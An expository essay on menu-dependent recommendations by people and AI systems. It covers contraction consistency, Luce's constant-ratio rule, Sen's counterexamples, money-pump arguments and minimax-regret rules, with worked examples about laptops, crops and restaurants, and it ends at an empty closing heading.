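# Menu-Dependent AI Recommendations and Whether They Can Be Justified

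## What it means for a recommendation to depend on the menu

A recommendation is menu-dependent when the way an adviser ranks two options, or how likely it is to pick one over the other, changes because other options were added to or removed from the list. The adviser may be a person, a committee, a formula or an AI system. Economists and decision theorists have studied this pattern since the mid-twentieth century, mostly to test whether someone's choices could come from a single stable ranking. Researchers now run the same test on language models.

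Suppose a customer has narrowed the search to two laptops, A and B, and asks an AI shopping assistant which to buy. The assistant recommends A. The customer then finds a third laptop, C, and asks again with all three on the list. This time the assistant recommends B, even though the customer's needs and the descriptions of A and B haven't changed.

An old joke about this is attributed, perhaps wrongly, to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. She comes back and says there is also cherry. "In that case," he replies, "I'll have blueberry." The joke is funny because the cherry pie seems to give him no reason to switch from apple to blueberry.

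### Two consistency conditions and a fixed scale

A menu is the set of options from which the adviser makes a recommendation. A choice function gives the option, or tied options, that the adviser would pick from each possible nonempty menu. A ranking lists options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and makes no reference to menus. Two conditions determine whether a choice function could have come from a ranking.

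The first condition is contraction consistency. If a rule picks an option from a menu, it must also pick that option from every smaller menu that contains it. For example, if the tallest person in the country lives in Leeds, she is also the tallest person in Leeds. The economist Amartya Sen called this property alpha. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) traces it to the statistician Herman Chernoff, with a precursor in John Nash's work. The shopping assistant violates the condition because it picks B from the three laptops but not from the pair {A, B}. For an adviser that always recommends a single option, the condition also means that adding an option to the menu can change the recommendation only to the new option.

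The companion condition, property beta, governs ties when a menu grows. If a rule picks both X and Y from a menu, it must pick both or neither once options are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of friends choosing among three restaurants within walking distance. They narrow the choice to X and Y and see no reason to favour either. Then they learn that they have a car and can reach two more restaurants. One of the new restaurants may be better than both X and Y, but if X is still among their picks, Y must be too.

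For a finite set of options, a choice function satisfies both conditions exactly when each option can be assigned a fixed number such that the function always picks whatever has the highest number on the menu. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) states this theorem and refers to a 1988 textbook by David Kreps for the proof.

A rule that always picks the options with the highest number satisfies both conditions, because a winner stays a winner when other options are removed, and two options with equal numbers are either both picked or both rejected. Conversely, if a rule satisfies both conditions, we can use its picks to assign the numbers. The options it picks from the entire stock get the top number and are set aside, the options it picks from the remainder get the next number down, and so on until none are left. For any menu,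 consider the first round in which the rule picked something on that menu. Everything on the menu was still in the pool, so by contraction consistency the rule also picks those same options from the menu itself. If it picked another option from the menu too, that option would tie there with one the rule had picked from the larger pool, so by property beta the rule would have picked both in that round. The rule therefore picks exactly the options on the menu with the highest number.

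An adviser that always names exactly one option never declares a tie, so it meets the second condition automatically. Tyson and Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, both point out that contraction consistency alone is then enough to ensure that the adviser's choices fit a fixed scale.

An assistant that always recommends the most expensive laptop has a fixed scale and satisfies both conditions, so passing this test does not show that a recommendation is good. An adviser that fails does not always pick the *highest* option on a fixed scale, according to the theorem, but it may still have such a scale. Tyson studies choosers who "satisfice", Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough. In Tyson's example, four options are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. Facing all four, the chooser accepts anything worth at least 1. Without the option worth 0 there is less to compare, and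 the chooser accepts only the option worth 3. The option worth 1 is therefore accepted on the long menu and rejected on the short one. This violates contraction consistency, even though the four values stayed the same and only the chooser's threshold rose.

### Why cycles force menu dependence

A rule's choices between pairs of options can be enough to make menu dependence unavoidable. Suppose a rule picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. It has to pick something from {A, B, C}, but whichever option it picks, it rejects that option in one of the pairs.

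- If it picks A, contraction consistency requires A from {A, C}, where the rule picks C.
- If it picks B, contraction consistency requires B from {A, B}, where the rule picks A.
- If it picks C, contraction consistency requires C from {B, C}, where the rule picks B.

A rule that sounds sensible can produce cycles of this kind. Koch and colleagues give three lotteries, each of which pays one of three amounts with equal probability: A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. Suppose an adviser compares two lotteries at a time and recommends the one that is more likely to pay more. If the draws are independent, A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. An adviser that compared averages would avoid the cycle by calling every pair a tie, since all three lotteries pay 5 on average. Choosing the more likely winner sounds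 about as sensible for any single pair, but an adviser that follows this rule cannot pick just one lottery from all three without breaking contraction consistency.

As Dean notes, the pairwise choices alone break neither condition, because both conditions compare a menu with a smaller menu inside it, and no pair contains another pair. The violation occurs once all three options are on the menu. A rule can also break a condition without any cycle in its pairwise choices. The shopping assistant might well prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and still pick B when it sees all three.

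### When the adviser deals in odds

So far the adviser has given the same answer to the same question every time. Many AI systems do not, and some return a probability for each option instead of a single pick. For these the natural condition is the constant-ratio rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in the 1950s: the odds of choosing A rather than B are the same in every menu that contains both. Under this rule each option has a positive strength v, and the adviser picks A with a probability equal to v(A) divided by the sum of the strengths of everything on the menu. Divide the probability of A by that of B and the sum cancels:

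P(A)/P(B) = v(A)/v(B)

The other options no longer appear in the formula. Let the strengths of A, B and C be 6, 3 and 1. The first two rows below follow from the rule, and the last two break it.

| Menu | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Odds of A to B | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 67% | 33% | – | 2 to 1 | A |
| A, B, C, constant ratio | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 to 1 | A |
| A, B, C, odds shifted | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.25 to 1 | A |
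| A, B, C, order reversed | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.8 to 1 | B |

In the second row, A loses seven points because C draws its share from A and B in proportion to their shares, which is not menu dependence. In the third row the odds have shifted, but an adviser that always announces its most probable option would still announce A, so nobody who saw only its recommendations would notice. Consistent recommendations therefore don't establish that the constant-ratio rule holds. If the rule does hold, the most probable option is always the one with the greatest strength, so the announced picks satisfy contraction consistency.

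If the adviser instead draws its answer at random according to these probabilities, even the well-behaved adviser in the first two rows will recommend A from the pair and B from the trio in 20% of cases (two thirds times 30%). This is Morgenbesser's reversal, and it happens although the odds haven't changed. A single reversal is therefore poor evidence of menu dependence in a system that answers at random.

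The two conditions are more closely related than they look. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) proved that Luce's axiom, in a form that allows zero probabilities, is equivalent to two requirements together. The options with any chance of selection must be the best on the menu according to a fixed ranking, and the relative odds among them must stay the same from menu to menu. In effect, the adviser ranks the options and then breaks ties using a lottery with fixed weights.

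Luce's formula also has the same form as the softmax, the function a language model uses to turn its scores into probabilities. A language model can still violate the constant-ratio rule, because it computes its scores after reading the entire list, so the strength of A can change from one list to another.

In practice, the odds between two options depend on what else is on the menu. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a values survey with the question "How important is family in your life?" When "not at all important" is among the answers, a model might put 84% on "very important" and 7% on "not very important". Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The top answer stays the same, but its odds against "not very important" fall from 12:1 to 5:1. The drop from 84% to 75% alone violates the constant-ratio rule, under which removing an option can only raise the probabilities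 of those that remain.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured this at scale on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Every kind of option they added changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, typically by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.7. On a set of banking queries, the top answer changed in only 5–6% of cases for most added options, but in 15% when the added option was a paraphrase of the rival. Some of those changes are probably noise, since two identical calls to Jev usually give slightly different numbers, but the estimated shifts in odds correct for that. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Of six axioms of rational choice, the models satisfied the constant-ratio condition least well, and the third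 option in that test was strictly dominated, so no sensible chooser would want it.

### One name for several conditions

Writers on this subject use the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to mean different things. Nash used the condition in 1950 for bargaining problems with a single agreed outcome, where it amounts to contraction consistency. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, list several conditions from other authors that are equivalent to Nash's in their setting. Koch and colleagues use the name for property alpha, and Rajput and colleagues use it for the constant-ratio rule.

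The best-known condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives" comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who studied procedures that combine several people's rankings into one group ranking. It requires that if each person ranks A against C the same way in two situations, the group must also rank A against C the same way in both, even if people's opinions of B change. Arrow's condition concerns changes in opinion over a fixed list of options, whereas menu dependence concerns changes to the list itself.

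The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives an example in which three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB in one situation, and BAC, CAB and BCA in another. Both times the first voter puts A above C and the other two put C above A, so Arrow's condition requires the group's ranking of A and C to stay the same.

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. In the first situation, all three options have 3 points. In the second, C has 3 and A has 2. The group has gone from a tie to preferring C, although no voter changed their mind about A and C, so the Borda count fails Arrow's condition. But if the group computes the totals once and then picks the available option with the highest total, it has a fixed scale and always satisfies contraction consistency. Majority voting on pairs satisfies Arrow's condition, because the result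 depends only on how voters rank the two options being compared. But in the first situation A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so by the cycle argument above, majority voting fails contraction consistency.

Under Arrow's theorem, no procedure for more than two options can meet all of his conditions together. The theorem does not justify an assistant changing which of two laptops it recommends to a single customer with a single set of needs.

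### "Better" and what else is on sale

The flip seems objectionable mostly because of how recommendations sound. "A is better than B" has the same form as "A is heavier than B", and it normally sounds true or false regardless of what else is on sale. Suppose the assistant's first answer meant that A is the better laptop for this customer, and its second meant that B is. If neither the laptops nor the customer changed in between, at least one answer was wrong. The fixed scale in the theorem formalizes this reasoning.

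The right answer to some questions depends on which other options are available. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) uses the example of picking the median. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, while the median of 2, 5 and 1 is 2. Both answers are correct, even though the third number changes the choice between 2 and 5, because "median" describes a place in a list. Sen argued that ordinary choices can also depend on the menu for good reasons. But the customer asked which laptop to buy, not which was in the middle of the range, and very likely heard both answers as verdicts on the laptops. Anyone who defends both answers has to explain why C should affect the choice between A and B.

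## When a third option gives a reason to change the choice

Sen supplied some of the best-known explanations. In one, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket (y) or take nothing (x). She would enjoy the apple, but taking the last one would be rude, so she takes nothing. If the basket also held a second apple (z), she would take y. She therefore picks x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. Her picks follow the same pattern as the laptop assistant's two answers and also violate contraction consistency, but they make sense once we know about her manners.

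Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, drew the general conclusion that a list of someone's picks is neither consistent nor inconsistent until we know something outside the picks, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, supports this conclusion with a thought experiment. In it, the guest has a twin who has the same beliefs and makes the same picks but doesn't care about manners. The twin takes an apple when there are two and leaves the last one for no reason. Her picks are incoherent, unlike the guest's, even though the two lists are identical.

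### What the menu reveals and what it changes

In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts tea at a distant acquaintance's house rather than stay at home, but he stays at home if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. He never wanted cocaine and he still likes tea, but he has learned something about his host. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the switch by separating the options on the menu from the outcomes the man cares about. He ranks tea in a house without cocaine above staying at home, and staying at home above tea in a house with cocaine. When the menu contains only "tea" and "stay at home", accepting could lead to either kind of house, but once the host offers cocaine, the man knows which kind it is.

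R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published a case like this in 1957. A waiter in an unfamiliar restaurant offers steak or fish, and the customer orders fish. The waiter then returns to say that there are also frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak. The customer believes that only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and he wouldn't trust a lesser restaurant to cook a steak.

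Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, a bad steak 2, and the fish 6 however good the kitchen is. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that the kitchen is good, the steak is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 on average, so he orders fish. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises his estimate to 80%, the steak is worth 8.4 on average, so he orders steak. Only the probability has changed, not how much he values each dish, and any other news that raised it above 50% would also have led him to order steak.

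Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, sort these cases by whether one can state what the chooser cares about without mentioning the menu. The diner cares about the quality of the steak, which one can describe without mentioning the other dishes. He uses the menu only as evidence of that quality, so his menu dependence is informative. The guest cares about not taking the last apple, and whether an apple is the last depends on what else is in the basket. Adding a second apple lets her take the first without breaking the norm, even though she learns nothing new about the first apple, so her menu dependence is norm-based.

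Such criteria can also come from sources other than good manners. Baccelli discusses a case from a 1997 article by Sen about a liberal reader under an authoritarian regime. The reader buys the official newspaper when a dissident one is also on sale, but buys nothing when the official paper is the only one, because he doesn't want the regime to choose for him. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also include an arbitrator who settles a bargain by looking at how far each side falls short of the most it could have got, which is similar to the reasoning behind minimax regret.

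Informative and norm-based reasons differ in whether they persist after the added option is removed. Suppose the man hears about the cocaine, and the host then says that there is only tea today. He will still stay at home, because he remembers what he learned. Baccelli uses this to object to Sen. The menus in a choice function have no order, so we should ask what the man would pick from each menu once he has learned everything he can from all of them. By that standard he refuses tea from both menus, and his choices are consistent. The objection doesn't work against the apple example, because the norm applies again once the second apple is removed, whatever the guest has seen before.

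Baccelli's objection also assumes that every menu comes from the same host. Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996), in *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, describe a woman who eats at three different restaurants on three evenings:

| Evening | Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salmon $2.50, steak $4.00 | Salmon |
| 2 | Salmon $2.50, frog's legs $4.50 | Frog's legs |
| 3 | Frog's legs $4.50, steak $4.00 | Steak |

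Her choices form a cycle even though her tastes are consistent. She ranks a good steak first, then frog's legs, then salmon, then a bad steak, and she takes frog's legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen. Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove that such cycles are hard to rule out. If a chooser's beliefs about quality can differ from menu to menu, even by a tiny amount, then any rule that breaks ties in a fixed way and always picks an option she is certain she prefers will produce a cycle under some beliefs. An observer who wrote down "steak" as a single option before the first dinner would record intransitive choices. Examining the steaks might not help either, because her choices depend on what she believes about them, and the first restaurant's steak may have been excellent.

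What a chooser learns from a third option can also lead her to pick the worse of the other two. In a model from *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), a chooser finds it hard to compare x with y but easily sees that y is better than z. Seeing z therefore raises her estimate of y, and she picks y although x is better. She has learned something true about y and used it sensibly, but she would have chosen better without it. In this model, z has the same effect when she can't choose it, as long as she sees it.

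### Describing the options in full

Many decision theorists would rather keep the consistency conditions and blame the way Sen describes the options. For the apple, their argument goes like this:

1. Contraction consistency compares picks of the same option from two menus.
2. A full description of an option includes everything about it that the chooser cares about.
3. The guest cares whether the apple she takes is the last one.
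4. So "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options.
5. So she never rejected from the short menu an option that she picked from the long one.

Her choices now fit a fixed scale on which taking an apple and leaving one scores 2, taking nothing scores 1, and taking the last apple scores 0. In both situations she picks the highest-scoring option available. Baccelli does the same for a polite eater who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If the slices are described by weight, the eater takes the small slice from {small, medium} and the medium one from {small, medium, large}, which violates the condition. Describing them by rank removes the violation, because he takes the second largest every time.

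Anyone can defend any menu-dependent choice this way. Morgenbesser can say that blueberry pie when cherry is available is a different option from blueberry pie when cherry isn't. If descriptions of options may always mention the menu, no option appears on two menus, and no choice can violate contraction consistency. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, which Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018) examines at length. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, visit Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. He explains the circle by saying that staying at home is a different option when the alternative is mountaineering, because then it makes him look like a coward. If we count staying at home as two options, his preferences are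 no longer circular. From best to worst, they are home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering. But anyone with circular preferences could split an option this way, even without a reason like Maurice's.

Broome restricts the splitting by letting us treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A person can reasonably want to avoid being rude, so the guest may count the last apple as a separate option. Morgenbesser isn't going to eat the cherry pie, so its presence gives him no reason to like blueberry more or less unless it is evidence about the blueberry. His reversal therefore remains a violation. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) amends the rule so that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The amendment matters for outcomes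 so unlike each other that a reasonable person might neither prefer one nor be indifferent.

Broome's rule requires someone to judge which differences are worth caring about. That is unwelcome to followers of David Hume, who hold that we can use reason to check whether preferences fit together but not to condemn a preference taken alone. Broome thinks they must either give up that view or accept that the consistency conditions rule out nothing. Mamou disagrees. He thinks decision theory assumes that a description captures what matters to the agent, and that judging the description belongs to a separate theory.

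Mamou reports a reply from James Dreier, who would ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between the two options. If he prefers mountaineering because refusing it would feel cowardly, his preferences are fine. If he simply hadn't noticed that they form a circle, they are irrational. Dreier would check by asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering or staying at home when the alternative was Rome, a preference that no real choice could reveal. Mamou objects that another person might have the same circle for a different reason, perhaps because she gets homesick only when she has chosen Rome over home, and Dreier would then be asking about the wrong pair. Still, Dreier's question is easier to put to a customer than Broome's, since she only needs to know what she cares about.

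*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) proposes a measure of how much explanation a set of choices needs. It lets the chooser use different rankings for different menus and counts the fewest rankings that account for every choice. A chooser who needs only one is consistent in the ordinary sense. Luce and Raiffa's diner needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. With N options, N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choice, so an explanation that uses that many rules nothing out. An explanation that uses only two rules out a great deal when N is large, because almost every possible pattern then needs N − 1.

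The number of rankings needed to explain a set of choices is a crude guide, as its inventors admit. Always taking the second-largest slice from a stock of 1,000 requires ten rankings, and always picking the median of 1,000 candidates requires more than 800, although both rules are easy to follow. Someone who saw only the choices would find the median rule almost as hard to explain as random choice.

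Bossert and Suzumura keep the options' descriptions unchanged and state the norm separately, as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that the chooser may not take from it. In the apple example, the list has one pair, which forbids taking the apple from {nothing, apple}. The chooser removes the forbidden options and picks the best of the rest according to one fixed ranking. The guest always ranks an apple above nothing, but the norm permits only "nothing" on the short menu. It permits every option on the long menu, so she takes an apple there. Bossert and Suzumura call such choices norm-conditionally rationalizable, and they work out exactly which patterns of choice qualify under a given norm.

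It matters that the norm is given, because Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limit on what a norm may forbid. For any set of picks, one could write a norm that forbids everything the chooser didn't pick, and the picks would pass. Bossert and Suzumura say they don't endorse arbitrary norms. The method is useful only when we know the norm from somewhere other than the choices it is supposed to justify. An operator could meet that requirement by writing down the assistant's rules before anyone looks at its recommendations.

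Bhattacharyya and colleagues build a general framework for redescribing options in this way and conclude that it doesn't refute Sen, because nobody can tell which descriptions to use without knowing what the chooser is after. Baccelli agrees on that point but rejects Sen's further claim that every consistency condition has reasonable exceptions. In each of Sen's examples, he finds a description, faithful to how the chooser sees the situation, under which contraction consistency holds. For a person judging advice, both positions mean that someone has to explain what differs between the menus and why it matters, whether they call the result an exception to the condition or a better description of the options.

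### Paying to end up where you started

Another, more practical complaint is that a menu-dependent chooser will lose money. The usual argument is about people whose preferences run in a circle. In Gustafsson's version, a professor in 1955 holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A for the money. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap. The professor pays to move from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, and ends up with the same contract and $60 less. This scheme is called a money pump, and the dean can keep repeating it.

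The laptop assistant may have no such circle, but a seller could exploit its switch too. Suppose the customer owns A and will pay $20 to move to whichever laptop the assistant recommends.

| The seller's move | Assistant recommends | Customer then holds | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | A | $0 |
| Puts B and C on the counter, offers B for A plus $20 | B | B | $20 |
| Takes C away, offers A for B plus $20 | A | A | $40 |

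A customer who knows that the seller will take C away can see that the first swap leads to the second, so she keeps A and her $40. Gustafsson accepts this reply to the dean's scheme too. He holds that a money pump counts against someone only if she knows the entire set-up in advance, since losing money to a person who knows more than you do doesn't show that you are irrational. By that standard, a bad restaurant that lists frog's legs to sell its steak fools Luce and Raiffa's diner but doesn't show that he is irrational.

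In Gustafsson's example, the dean asks for money first, so the professor pays even with foresight. The dean offers to secure contract A for $20 and end the meeting. If the professor declines, the dean will offer B for free, then C for free, and if the professor declines those too, A stays in place at no cost. Reasoning backwards, the professor sees that C would win a last choice between C and A. Turning down B would therefore mean getting C, so the professor would take B. Declining to pay now would then mean getting B, and A is worth more than $20 over B, so the professor pays for A, even though declining every offer would have kept it for free.

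The same method works on the laptop customer. The seller says she can either pay $20 and keep A, or choose any one of A, B and C for free. She knows that she will take B if all three are available. Comparing only A and B, she prefers A by more than $20, so she pays, although she could have declined and then picked A for free. This time she loses money because she foresees her choice and pays to avoid being offered C.

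She might resolve to decline the offer and then take A no matter how B looks next to C. That would save her the $20, but either she picks A while still preferring B, or she has stopped preferring B on that menu. Gustafsson argues that if an agent escapes the money pump by giving up the preferences it targets, the money-pump argument has succeeded. Some versions of sticking to a plan also conflict with a principle he relies on throughout, that only what an agent can still reach should matter to her choice.

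Others accept that the money pump works but deny that it proves anything about rationality. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) separates the claim that such an agent can be exploited from the claim that exploitation shows irrationality, and notes that critics have disputed both. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, Rabinowicz reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi rejected all arguments that depend on a sequence of choices over time, and disagrees with him. Another reply is that paying $20 for A when it was free is a different and worse outcome than paying $20 for it when it wasn't. This is the same move Maurice made, and Gustafsson answers it with his rule for when two outcomes count as the same.

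The money pump doesn't work on everyone who violates contraction consistency. Suppose the guest can either pay a dollar now and leave with nothing, or wait until a second apple arrives and then choose for free. She won't pay, because she would like to take one apple of two. The diner won't pay to keep his fish either. If he knows in advance that the waiter is about to mention frog's legs, he already thinks better of the kitchen and wants the steak. The laptop customer does pay, because when she thinks about it beforehand, C gives her no reason to want B.

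### Naming the fact

A customer who gets a different answer after adding C can ask what fact C's presence reveals or changes, and whether that fact matters to the choice between A and B. Suppose A costs $900, B $1,200 and C $1,500.

C's listing might mention that its maker, which also makes B, repairs all its current models free for seven years, while A's maker offers two. The customer has then learned something about B that favours it over A. If C sells out, the assistant should still recommend B, since the repair policy hasn't changed. If it goes back to A, the repair policy wasn't the reason it switched to B.

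Or the customer's employer might refuse to pay for the most expensive model on any quote. B breaks that rule when the quote lists only A and B, but not when it also lists C, which costs more. The assistant should therefore go back to A when C sells out. The rule justifies the change only if it exists and the assistant knew about it, so the customer should check both.

A third option can reveal facts that are true but don't help the customer choose between A and B. C's listing may show that the shop delivers everything free, which applies equally to A and B. Or C may be slower than B and cost $300 more, which makes B look like a bargain. B is better value than C, but the customer wasn't going to buy C, and if she already knew B's speed and price, she has learned nothing about whether B is better than A.

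## Rules that minimise regret

An added option can also matter because choosing it might have turned out better. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop without knowing whether the year will be dry or wet, and cannot assign a probability to either. In decision theory, the regret of an option in a given state of the world is the difference between its payoff in that state and the payoff of the best option on the menu. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes regret as the degree to which an action falls short of the best if that state is the true one. Regret in this sense does not depend on whether the farmer feels sorry afterwards.

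The minimax regret rule goes back to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. It finds each option's largest regret over all the states and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If u(x, s) is what option x pays in state s, then

regret of x in s = (highest u(y, s) for any y on the menu) − u(x, s)

Suppose crop A pays 6 whether the year is dry or wet. Crop B pays 10 in a dry year and 3 in a wet one, and crop C pays 0 in a dry year and 12 in a wet one. The table shows each crop's regret in a dry year, then in a wet one.

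| Menu | Best payoff | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10, 6 | 4, 0 | 0, 3 | – | B |
| A, B, C | 10, 12 | 4, 6 | 0, 9 | 10, 0 | A |

When only A and B are available, their largest regrets are 4 and 3, so the rule picks B. Adding crop C raises the best wet-year payoff from 6 to 12, which adds 6 to the wet-year regret of both A and B. The largest regrets for A, B and C are then 6, 9 and 10, so the rule picks A. This violates contraction consistency, because the rule picks A from all three crops but not from A and B alone.

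With two options, the rule picks whichever has the bigger lead over the other in any single state. B leads A by 4 in a dry year, while A leads B by only 3 in a wet one, so B wins. B also beats C, by a lead of 10 to 9. B therefore beats either rival alone but loses when all three are on the menu. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) shows that pairwise picks can even form a cycle. In a simple case with three states, X pays 0, 1 and 3, Y pays 3, 0 and 1, and Z pays 1, 3 and 0. Y leads X by 3 in the first state, and X never leads Y by more than 2, so Y beats X. For the same reason, Z beats Y and X beats Z.

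All this assumes that the farmer plants one crop. If she can split the field, or an adviser can randomise, the rule will mix two options whenever either might be better, according to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). Here it would put 4/7 of the field under B and 3/7 under A, which limits the largest regret to about 1.7. Once C is available, the best mix is 10/19 B and 9/19 C, with no A. The mixed rule is therefore menu-dependent too, but in the opposite direction. Adding C removes A from the mix, whereas it makes A the recommended crop when the farmer can plant only one.

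### Why planners use it

Savage was looking for an alternative to the maximin rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, which picks the option with the best worst case. Maximin is not menu-dependent, and it would pick A from both menus because A never pays less than 6. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic". Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, illustrates this complaint with a randomised trial of two medical treatments. Maximin ignores the trial's results. Minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment that did better on average, at least in common settings with balanced trials.

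Anderson and Zachary give another reason to prefer minimax regret. If every option does terribly in one scenario, maximin chooses the option that does slightly less terribly there, even if it does much worse in every other scenario. Minimax regret gives that scenario little weight because the choice makes little difference there. When Anderson and Zachary drew costs at random for three options in two equally likely scenarios, minimax regret led to an average cost of 0.329, against 0.343 for the worst-case rule. The gain is modest, but minimax regret achieved it without using probabilities.

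Public bodies like the rule because it is a fixed procedure that doesn't rely on probabilities others could dispute, which protects them from accusations of favouring one firm. In Britain, National Grid has used it, under the name "least worst regret", in its annual review of which reinforcements to the electricity network to start.

### What an added option cannot do

An added option can change the regrets of the others only by raising the best payoff in some state. If, in every state, some existing option (not necessarily the same one each time) already pays at least as much as the new one, the regrets of the existing options stay the same, and so does the choice among them. A crop that pays 5 in both years is worse than A in both, so adding it doesn't change the regrets of A or B. Adding a crop that pays 6.5 in a dry year and 4 in a wet one doesn't change them either. Neither A nor B beats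 this crop in both years, but B still pays the most in a dry year and A in a wet one. The rule might pick a new crop of this kind, but adding one would never make it switch from B to A.

For this reason minimax regret can't produce the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy that is worse than one option in every respect makes that option more popular. It also can't justify the shifts that *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found, because the third option in that test was strictly dominated.

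This immunity depends on measuring each option against the best one. In *Maximin Safety*, Gulko and Leung (2015) study a rule that measures each option's margin above the worst option in each state and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. They illustrate it with hunters fleeing a bear, each of whom only needs to outrun the slowest. Under this rule A and B tie, since each is the worse crop in one kind of year. If a crop that pays 5 in both years is added, A is never the worst, so the rule picks A. If the added crop instead pays 7 and 2, the rule picks B. A seed merchant could therefore get either crop recommended by stocking an inferior version of it. Gulko and Leung also give an example in which a decoy reverses a strict preference.

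The formula for regret doesn't depend on the order of the list, so order can't affect the choice. Adding an exact clone can't either, because its payoff is never higher than the original's. A near-clone can raise the best payoff in any state only by as much as it improves on the original, so it can reverse a choice only if the options' largest regrets were already within about that amount of each other. But a clone of the winning option ties with it, and an adviser that breaks ties by choosing the first one listed will bring back an order effect.

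### Averaging removes the dependence

Suppose the farmer does have probabilities, and minimises her average regret instead of her largest. In each state, an option's regret is the best available payoff minus its own payoff. Averaging over states gives

expected regret of x = (expected best payoff) − (expected payoff of x)

An option's expected regret is the expected value of the best payoff on the menu minus the option's own expected payoff. The first term is the same for every option on the menu, so minimising expected regret means maximising expected payoff, and adding or removing other options doesn't change how two options rank. If dry and wet years are equally likely, the expected regrets of A and B are 2 and 1.5 without C, and 5 and 4.5 with it, so B is better by 0.5 in both cases. The reversal in the crop example therefore comes from comparing maximum regrets instead of expected ones.

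A converse also holds for rules that combine an option's regrets into a single score that varies continuously and never improves when a regret grows. Anderson and Zachary prove that if changing a third option never alters such a rule's ranking of the other two, the rule must minimise expected cost for some set of probabilities. Their proof relies on the fact that changing the third option's payoff in one state can add the same amount to both of the other options' regrets in that state. For the ranking to stay the same after every such addition, it must depend only on the differences between regrets, with a fixed weight for each state.

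Counting regret for some options but not others makes choices depend on the menu again, even when the rule uses probabilities. *Choice overload and asymmetric regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2017) gives the example of a shopper who will like either rose jam or hibiscus jam, with equal probability, but doesn't know which. The jam she likes is worth 5 to her and the other is worth 1. Buying nothing is worth 0, and regret counts double. If the shop stocks one jam, its expected value is 3, and she buys it. If it stocks both, she has a one-half chance of picking the wrong one, and regret then subtracts 2 × 4 = 8. Each jam is now worth 3 − 4 = −1, so she buys nothing. Her ranking of the two jams would follow expected payoff on any menu, but she treats buying nothing as a choice she can't regret. An assistant would make the same error if it subtracted regret for missed opportunities from the scores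 of products but not from the score of "don't buy".

### Adding an option to make another win

The rule responds to any option that is the best in some state, so a seller can design an option to change its recommendation. Let D be a crop that loses 5 in a dry year and pays 25 in a wet one.

| Menu | Largest regret of A | B | C | D | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 3 | – | – | B |
| A, B, C | 6 | 9 | 10 | – | A |
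| A, B, C, D | 19 | 22 | 13 | 15 | C |

Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the single best in some state can be made to win by adding another option that does far better in that state and badly elsewhere. This method fails if the rule measures shortfalls from the median option, since one extreme payoff hardly moves a median.

The problem also arises without any intent to deceive. In one of their examples, a planner can build any combination of three projects, P, Q and R, whose costs don't affect one another. A planner who follows the rule builds P and Q if R isn't on the list, but only Q if it is. The firm behind P loses its contract when R is added to the list, even though R is never built.

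### Chernoff's objection and Milnor's axioms

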